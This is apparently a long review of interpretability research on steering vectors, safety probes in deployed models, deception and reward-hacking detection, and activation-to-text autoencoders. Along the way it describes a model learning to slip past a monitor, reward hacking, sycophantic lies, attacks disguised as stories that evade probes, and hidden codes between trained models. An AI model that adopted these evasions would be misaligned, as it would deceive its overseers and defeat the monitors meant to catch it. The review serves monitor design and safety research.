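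Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that detect a concept but steer the model away from it when added. They found these inverted directions in individual attention heads of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with at least three for each of five concepts in every model. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction separated wealth-seeking text from other text with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often. They picked the clearest cases, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

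A standard method steers the heads that best detect a concept, all with the same sign. To correct it, Torop and colleagues first steered each head on its own and checked whether later heads then represented the concept as more or less present. If less, they reversed that head's sign. This improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments, by up to 138%, so the uncorrected method had probably been steering some heads in the wrong direction in many of them.

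A steering vector can also work on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. Torop and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues (2024) found vectors that worked on most inputs but had the opposite effect on 3% to 50% of them, depending on the model, dataset and layer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tried several ways of writing the training prompts. Each raised the model's average preference for the intended answer but lowered that preference on 29% to 43% of the test questions. For the six datasets that responded worst, the figure was around half. The paper measures preference as the difference between the scores of two answer options, so a lower preference does not necessarily change the model's answer.

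Tan and colleagues blamed accidental correlations in the training prompts. The 2025 paper found that steering is weaker and less reliable when the activation differences between paired prompts point in different directions. Suppose each difference has length 1 and any two have an average cosine similarity of c. With many pairs, their mean, which is the steering vector, has length √c and an average cosine similarity of √c with the individual differences. This is 0.71 at c = 0.5 but only 0.32 at c = 0.1, so the vector then poorly represents any particular prompt.

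By the same arithmetic, the vector needs about 9 pairs at c = 0.5 and 81 at c = 0.1 to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its final direction, assuming the differences scatter independently around their mean. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that across 36 datasets, as expected, the vectors that steer best also tend to converge with the fewest samples. An engineer can therefore spot many bad vectors before using them, but collecting more data won't fix a vector if the differences behind it point in widely different directions.

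Yang and colleagues tested whether steering stays reliable when the language of the prompt changes. They built vectors from English examples and applied them to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With most methods, responses expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but 11 of the 13 methods, including prompting, reduced the relevance of responses more than they had in English. Difference of means kept only 46% of its overall benefit, while prompting kept all of it.

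### Side effects and what predicts success

The formula for a small push also applies to side effects. If g is the direction that a later feature is sensitive to, the push disturbs that feature whenever g · v isn't zero, as in the three-direction example.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether such disturbances are predictable. Duan took 300 SAE features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B, and added each feature's direction at a strength of 1. The paper measured stability, which is how consistently this changed the model's output across contexts, and collateral, which is how many later features changed noticeably for each unit of change in the output.

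Duan then tried to predict these from statistics that can be computed without steering, such as how close an entry's direction is to its neighbours and which output tokens it promotes. For the number of later features disturbed, predictions and results had a rank correlation of 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.56 to 0.63 in the other three models. In Llama, entries he predicted would be clean had about a quarter less collateral than those he predicted would be messy (0.209 against 0.281), but they were no more stable. The best single predictor differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

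Duan steered at a strength of 1, which limits what we can conclude from this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured activations of length 772 in a later layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and they steered there at strengths in the hundreds. Duan's pushes to that model were therefore probably far too small to change its text much, and stronger pushes may spread differently.

It may be easier to predict whether steering will work at all. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the activations of earlier layers to get token scores. He measures each layer's accuracy as how often the top-scoring token is already the right answer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and five models, the best layer's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering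 between continents raised the target answer's probability by 0.77, while steering between odd and even numbers barely worked.

Accuracy may be low because the model hasn't computed the answer yet, in which case no direction will help, or because the answer is there in a form that the final matrix can't decode. Halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small trained network could recover most answers to questions about geography, arithmetic and sequences, but the logit lens recovered none. Steering did little there and worked only in the last few layers.

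This predictor is narrower than the correlations suggest. Billa's concepts all have one-token answers, and success means raising that token's probability, so the prediction and the outcome both depend on the same final matrix. When he compared five tasks with different formats instead of matched pairs, the correlation fell to 0.18, which could easily be due to chance. His advice to steer at late layers also conflicts with AxBench, where difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the same model and 0.178 at layer 20. The difference between the tasks probably explains the conflict. Raising one token's probability requires a direction close to the output, while working a concept into a whole answer requires more processing in later layers.

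### Activations the model would never produce

Strong steering might fail because it gives later layers activations unlike those they received in training. An activation that is too long or too short, or that combines features that never occur together, could make those layers behave unpredictably even if the steering direction is correct. If so, moving the steered activation back towards normal ones should restore fluency.

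Luo and colleagues built a model to do this. They collected a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model and trained a diffusion model on them, the same type of model that generates images. During training, it sees mixtures of a real activation z and random noise ε,

zₜ = (1 − t)z + tε

and learns to turn noisy mixtures back into realistic activations. To repair a steered activation, the researchers mix it half and half with noise (t = 0.5) and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. Ideally, the concept survives and the unnatural parts don't.

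On Llama 3.1 8B, repairing steered activations with a diffusion model gave more fluent text at the same strength of the steered concept. This held for 500 SAE directions and for vectors for three personality traits. The benefit was largest when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. In a smaller Llama model, the benefit grew with the compute used to train the diffusion model. The diffusion model's error followed a power law in compute, with each 60-fold increase halving the gap to the lowest achievable error.

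Unnatural activations therefore cause some of the damage, but much of it remains after the repair. In Luo and colleagues' examples of steering towards an "evil" personality, the repaired text scores only 34 out of 100 for fluency. The repair also does some damage itself, since passing unsteered activations through it raised the language model's loss by 0.05. And because it treats each token separately, it can return an activation that is ordinary in general but wrong for its sentence.

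Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen have evidence that the effect of a push depends on which features it disturbs, as well as on how far it moves the activations from normal. They compared suppressing their three entries with applying random directions that changed the length and angle of the activations by the same amount. A strict test for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 answers with the three entries suppressed, but only 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The random directions did other damage, cutting the variety of the vocabulary by about a third.

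### Reading an error without correcting it

Basu and colleagues tested steering in a medical task, on mistakes that the model seemed to have the information to avoid, where steering would be most useful. Qwen 2.5 7B missed more than half of the hazardous messages, although a probe could tell them from harmless ones almost perfectly. The researchers tried four kinds of intervention, including one on Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. For Steerling-8B, the table covers only the messages that a physician wrote for the study.

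| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard-related SAE entries forced up | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
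| Qwen: steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, changing the relevant concepts was no better than changing random ones. Almost all of Steerling's concept activations were close to zero, so the named concepts may contribute little to the output. In Qwen, the steering vector did no better than a random one at low strength. At strength 5 it was clearly better, with a net gain of 10 messages, while the random vector had a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at strength 10.

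Two of the four methods are nearly the same. The paper's "activation patching" adds the average difference between caught and missed hazards at layer 22, and the steering vector adds the same kind of difference at layer 23. The researchers derived both from the same 144 messages they tested them on, which should have made the results look better than they would on new messages.

A more serious problem is how the researchers decided what counted as a miss. They used a program that searched each reply for keywords, and it overlooked replies that recommended urgent action in other words, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. With a better program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 misses had been misclassified. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because the same program classified steered and unsteered replies. But they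 also used its classifications to build the steering vector, so the vector may point partly towards wording that the program recognises, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes only in wording.

The headline gap of 53 percentage points is also unsound because it subtracts the share of hazards the model caught from the probe's AUROC. A fair comparison would set the probe's threshold so that it raises as many false alarms as the model, then count the hazards each catches.

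The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests, but the probes in AxBench also detected concepts well and steered badly, and that result doesn't have these problems. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, which requires only that the probe detect accurately, not that it steer well.

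## Probe tests, from benchmark to deployment

Google already runs alarms of the kind that Basu and colleagues suggest, using probes in its Gemini models to flag users who want help with cyberattacks. Such alarms avoid many of the problems described so far, but they have to work at a fixed threshold on conversations that are unlike their training examples and nearly all harmless.

### Training and running a probe

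Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, start with prompts labelled as attacks or as harmless. They run each prompt through the language model once and save the activations from a middle layer, one vector per token. The probe turns these vectors into a single score. The simplest version averages over the n tokens:

s = (w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · hₙ) / n
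p = σ(s + b)

Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −ln p for an attack and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless prompt. For an attack, the penalty is 0.11 if the probe gives p = 0.9 and 2.3 if it gives p = 0.1. The developer then uses a separate set of prompts to choose a threshold, and any prompt that scores above it raises an alarm.

Probes are the cheapest internal monitors to run because they use activations the model already computes to answer the user. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads every conversation, which can double the running cost if it is about as capable as the first. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor.

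A probe has no information beyond the text the model has read, though, because activations are a fixed function of that text. Xueping Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an ideal monitor that saw all of the text would do at least as well as any probe. In practice, a probe can reuse the model's processing of the text, which a small text classifier might need far more data to match.

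### Why a good score can mislead

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A probe catches 95% of the harmful conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million conversations, that gives

real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
share of alarms that are real: 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. The 1% false alarm rate in this example is realistic. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) allowed its probes a rate of at most 1% on ordinary chat, then measured how many deceptive answers the probes caught.

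AUROC, the usual benchmark score, does not reveal this problem because it averages over all thresholds. If 8% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case and the other 92% score lower than all of them, the AUROC is 0.92, which looks good. But the probe catches no harmful cases at any threshold with a false alarm rate below 8%.

Gao found a similar result in AgentDojo, a test in which an agent reads tool output containing instructions planted by an attacker. An agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B attempted each case ten times, and a probe had to predict which attempts would carry out the attacker's instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt carried out the instructions. With only 38 cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 8%. Two other monitors, with thresholds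 set for a 10% false alarm rate, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

Other benchmarks gave better results. Monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% of high-stakes inputs and 72% of future refusals at their 5% settings. These rates are useful, but well below what readers might expect from AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935.

Checking a task repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a probe has a 5% false alarm rate and checks a harmless task ten times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. A probe that monitors an agent over hundreds of steps therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one that checks a single chatbot answer.

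Setting a strict threshold requires many harmless examples. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. The chance that the actual false alarm rate is above α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 independent examples. For a rate below 0.01%, the developer needs about 30,000. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 harmless examples, too few to establish even a rate below 10% with the same confidence.

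A threshold can also stop working when the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates to a model shift the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold but leave AUROC almost the same. Rechecking AUROC after an update misses most of these failures, but developers can catch most of them with little effort by measuring the false alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts.

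### SAE probes against linear probes

An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, including one that reflects an accident of the training data. Researchers hoped that a probe restricted to a few SAE entries would do better on new data, because it would have to rely on meaningful concepts. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B.

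They took harmful and harmless requests from different public collections. They added jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to some of the harmful requests, and put some harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and ran the main test on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in the training data.

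- Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new data.
- The best single SAE entry couldn't fit even the training data.
- Probes on about 20 entries did well on familiar data but distinctly worse than linear probes on the new data.
- Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.
- Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAEs lose information relevant to harmful intent.

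The comparison slightly favours the linear probes, because the team had first used SAE probes to find and remove flaws in the dataset, such as prompts from one source that tended to end in brackets. Without that step, the linear probes might have learned those flaws. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that SAE probes did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in every setting they tested, so the result doesn't depend on one dataset.

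Researchers disagree about what this result implies about SAEs. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not help here, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one means either that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or that the SAE failed to learn it. Marks seems right that the test can't distinguish a bad SAE from a wrong hypothesis about probes. Either way, it is clear which kind of probe someone building an alarm should use.

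*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), the DeepMind team's later retrospective, concludes that the prediction about generalisation was mostly false. The team still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends building a dataset instead when the target is known.

### Probes on new kinds of falsehood

Linear probes did so well on harmful intent partly because the new test examples resembled the training examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on larger differences between training and test examples, using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 AUROC on that kind and transferred well to the other four.

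But the probes failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model answers a science question, then sees it again with a message from a user who claims expertise and gives a different answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, this counts as a sycophantic lie. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so a true one counts as the lie.

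A probe trained on this second dataset scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds. Reversing its predictions would raise the score to 0.72, so the probe had partly learned to detect literal truth with the sign flipped.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Some directions therefore do separate true from false in all of these cases, but finding them took labelled examples of each. Ying and colleagues also found a measure of similarity between two probes, u and v, that almost perfectly predicts how well one works on the other's data, with an R² of 0.98:

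similarity = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, so the similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. If v is nearly perfect on the test data, any probe whose scores correlate closely with v's will also do well, so the strong fit is not surprising. Computing the similarity also requires a probe already trained on the new kind of lie, so a developer can't use it as a warning about a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of.

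Training a model to be a chat assistant made the probes transfer less well to sycophancy. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59, respectively.

Deception probes can transfer even less well. The forum post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* covers three datasets and five models. Probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.9 on new examples from their own dataset but 0.468 on the other two. Only 11 of the 30 transfer scores were below 0.5, so those 11 must have averaged 0.41 or less to pull the mean that low. In those cases, the probes tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

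### Two attempts to improve transfer

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) limited what a probe can learn. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages differed most. They then gave a new probe only each activation's positions along those three directions.

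Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, this improved transfer between most pairs but reduced some scores when training and test data came from the same dataset. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. The results were similar in an 8-billion-parameter model. Some test sets were tiny, and the smallest had 22 examples. With 11 of each class, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11.

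Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, change the labels instead. A probe trained to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones may just learn that wrong answers tend to be longer or phrased differently. To prevent this, the researchers add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word is accurate. Correct and wrong answers each appear equally often with both words, so the probe can't predict the label from the answer or the word alone.

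Both types of probe were small neural networks trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They were then tested on two other question sets without retraining.

| Model | Test questions | Ordinary labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.69 |
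| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Probes trained on balanced labels did better in five of the six transfer tests. In Gemma and Llama, probes trained on ordinary labels did better on the original questions, as expected if they had learned shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. But the two types of probe also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Even the best transfer score, 0.74, is far too low for an alarm that must detect rare events accurately.

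### The labelling problem for deception

Researchers can check a trivia answer against a reference book, but they have no equivalent for deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main obstacle to progress is a lack of examples that the field can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Labelling an example therefore requires evidence of what the model believed and intended, which behaviour alone rarely provides.

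They illustrate the problem with three examples. A stick insect deceives predators without doing anything. A poker player deceives strategically, bluffing because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays, is harder to classify, because it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. To find out whether the dog is deceiving strategically, an experimenter could make the owner visibly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, its behaviour is probably a habit.

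In one AI example, a model learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it could have acquired a reflex to write more critically about some people. A detector of strategic deception should flag only the first case, but the model's descriptions of applicants could be identical in both.

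Researchers often get examples of deception by placing the model in a fictional scenario, where it may be following an instruction to play a part. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer may still be sincere.

Both objections apply to the datasets on which the truthfulness probes failed. A model told to pretend to be dishonest is playing a role. A model that switches to an expert's answer may have changed its mind, because a claim of expertise is a reason to reconsider. Some of the low scores may therefore come from debatable labels rather than from dishonesty that the probes missed. The success of the jointly trained probe doesn't show which explanation is right, because it shows only that the activations differ between the labelled groups.

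Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss several workarounds. A researcher can ignore intent and look for statements that the model believes to be false, but must still establish what the model believes. Training a model to deceive doesn't remove the problem, since it may learn only a reflex, such as giving wrong answers to anyone called Alice. A model's written reasoning sometimes states the intention outright, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider labels based on such statements sound for models of the time, but a detector tested only on these cases might recognise only explicit admissions. The DeepMind retrospective warns that such a detector could get an excellent benchmark score and still miss strategic deception.

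One suggestion is to run the model in closely related situations, change what it appears to believe, and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Each type of example needs its own investigation, so large labelled datasets take a lot of work to build.

### Probes in Gemini

Misuse is easier to label than deception because experts can judge a request for help with a cyberattack from its text. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Their simplest probe missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts.

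Averaging explains the failure, because a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt carries only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average score. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead avoids this, but it gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. One such design missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The design selected for further tests takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

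| Monitor | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe (learned token weights) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
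| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe missed more than two fifths of the disguised attacks, which are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The selected probe also missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, although the training data included attacks of this kind. The moving-average probe missed far fewer, but it raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

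Training an attention probe on long prompts also cut the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. Developers can therefore fix the problem with long prompts, which was mostly one of design and budget. The disguised attacks look harder to catch, since even the language model missed a fifth of them.

A false alarm rate of 0.7% is still high when attacks are rare. The selected probe catches 91% of short attacks, so if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model checks the uncertain ones. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second monitor, a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.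 The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

### Reward hacking

The most promising recent results are for reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designer wanted, for instance by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks.

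Goodfire's researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking a difference of means over simple, artificial code examples. They then looked for ordinary web text that strongly activates it. One passage described computers built to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These passages share little with the training examples except the idea of gaming a measure, which is good evidence that the direction represents something general. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the written reasoning.

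Reward hacking is also an easier target than rare misuse. If half of all runs are hacks, a probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate is correct 99% of the time it raises an alarm. A developer can then pause a run, or fix a task that allows cheating, without first checking thousands of false alarms.

The high rates depend partly on what counts as a hack. Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution despite being told to solve the problem independently. A probe that responds to any thought about testing could detect some of these, but it would also flag a model that notices a test and then does the work honestly.

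Sometimes a simpler check works as well as a probe. The forum post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with a planted bug in the grading program. Probes detected the resulting hacks almost perfectly, but so did searching the output for a number copied from the prompt. The experiment used a tiny model with one obvious hack, so it doesn't contradict Goodfire's results on agents. But it shows why researchers should compare a probe's score with that of the best check on the output.

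### Missed cases

Deployment produces good data on false alarms, because someone can review each alarm, but little data on missed cases. In the earlier example, a probe that catches 95% of harmful conversations misses 5 harmful ones per million conversations, or about one in 198,000 of those it doesn't flag. If it caught only 50%, it would miss about one in 20,000. Reviewers who read 20,000 random unflagged conversations would find an average of 0.1 missed cases with the better probe and 1 with the worse one. Even with the worse probe, they would find none 37% of the time.

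Developers can instead plant known attacks and count how many the probe catches, which takes much less work. But that measures detection only for attacks they thought of, and the Gemini results show that the detection rate depends heavily on the type of attack. Real attackers can also rephrase a request until it gets through, so the attacks that the probe misses may look quite different from those it catches. When the probe misses deception, even a reviewer who reads the conversation may not recognise it.

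## Experiments on translating activations into text

A language model that reads activations and describes them in English could reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only a target that someone chose in advance. But it is hard to check whether the model's descriptions are true.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles, an earlier version of the idea, are trained on examples with known answers. Researchers might tell a model to bring up paradoxes in quantum mechanics, record its activations during the conversation that follows, and train a second model, the oracle, to answer questions about those activations. The researchers know the correct answers because they gave the instruction. The oracle then has to generalise to questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested.

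An informal experiment in *Activation Oracles* (2025) shows how hard it is to demonstrate that reading a model's activations works better than questioning the model. Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* in fourteen details, three of them false. An oracle that read Qwen's activations marked three details as doubtful, and two of those were false. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its answer worked about as well.

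Oracles also give made-up answers, which can be based on the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about 10%. Given activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, one of their oracles produced an unfounded explanation about memorable brand names. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways, including giving the oracle activations from more layers. Their oracles were much nicer to use but only marginally more capable.

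Bauer and colleagues also warn that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. An activation carries a lot of information about the text that led to it, so an oracle can guess the text and then answer as any reader of it would. The answer may be right without revealing anything about what the model did with the text.

### How an NLA learns

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study and train them as follows:

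1. They run ordinary text through the original model, record the activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a full copy of the model, receives a prompt with a placeholder in it. The activation takes the place of the placeholder's token vector, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only those passages. A learned linear map with an offset turns its final activation into an estimate ĥ.
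4. The verbaliser receives a reward based on −‖h − ĥ‖². Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

A description can raise the fraction of variance explained (FVE) without being true, or even being in English.

Before training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never seen an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 hundreds of thousands of passages that broke off partway and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without a warm start, the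 text became garbled even as the FVE rose. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the writing style it learned during the warm start.

The verbaliser first learns what an explanation looks like from the guesses of another model, which had no access to the activations. Only experiments can show whether the later training corrects those guesses.

### What training improves

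Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. They tested whether the descriptions contained five kinds of information they expected the activations to hold, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best score on four of the five tests, so a higher FVE does not mean a more informative NLA when the target models differ.

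A language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions contain information, but not that an NLA was needed to get it.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. To measure it, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually still related to the text.

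Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this trend was too noisy for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

Later work on open models is less encouraging. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, this share rose as the FVE improved. Their measure is strict, since it may count a correct guess about what comes next as unsupported,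 and they used a different judge from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. These differences could explain some of the gap between the two papers' figures, but not why the share rose during training in Lek and colleagues' experiments and stayed flat in the earlier ones.

### Why the details are wrong

The activation may not contain the details. Dingeto (2026) tested this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using the released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes on the same activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. If the details are missing, a verbaliser that has learned to write specific descriptions has to get them from somewhere other than the activation.

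Dingeto also replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested made a noticeable difference when replaced. The test isn't sensitive, since a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test misses details at the same rate, the true figure would still be only around 7%. Paraphrasing the whole description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction score therefore depends much more on the general subject than on particular facts.

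The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* seems to contradict this. It found that about 90% of the specifics were false, yet the reconstructor relied heavily on named entities. In the post's example, the verbaliser writes "James is alive" when the text says "Mike is alive". Both findings can be right, because "James" still indicates that the text concerns a man with a common English name. Removing the name loses that information, while replacing it with another such name loses very little.

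### Tests for hidden codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, in which words carry information that a human reader wouldn't get from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes should preserve the meaning but destroy a code that depends on exact wording or order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but it also removed ordinary information.

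These tests could miss a code made of meaningful but false words. If "mirror" in a description always stood for a lamp, a French translation would preserve the code along with the literal meaning. Dingeto found such codes in a small artificial setting, where simple templates generated all the text and the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on some false words.

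To confirm that these were private codes, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's output. Where the codes occurred, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23 with the new reconstructor. The reconstruction still depended on true claims. The same check with an independent reconstructor would be a better test of the Claude NLAs than paraphrasing, though Dingeto's result doesn't show that they contain such codes.

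### Starting from false descriptions

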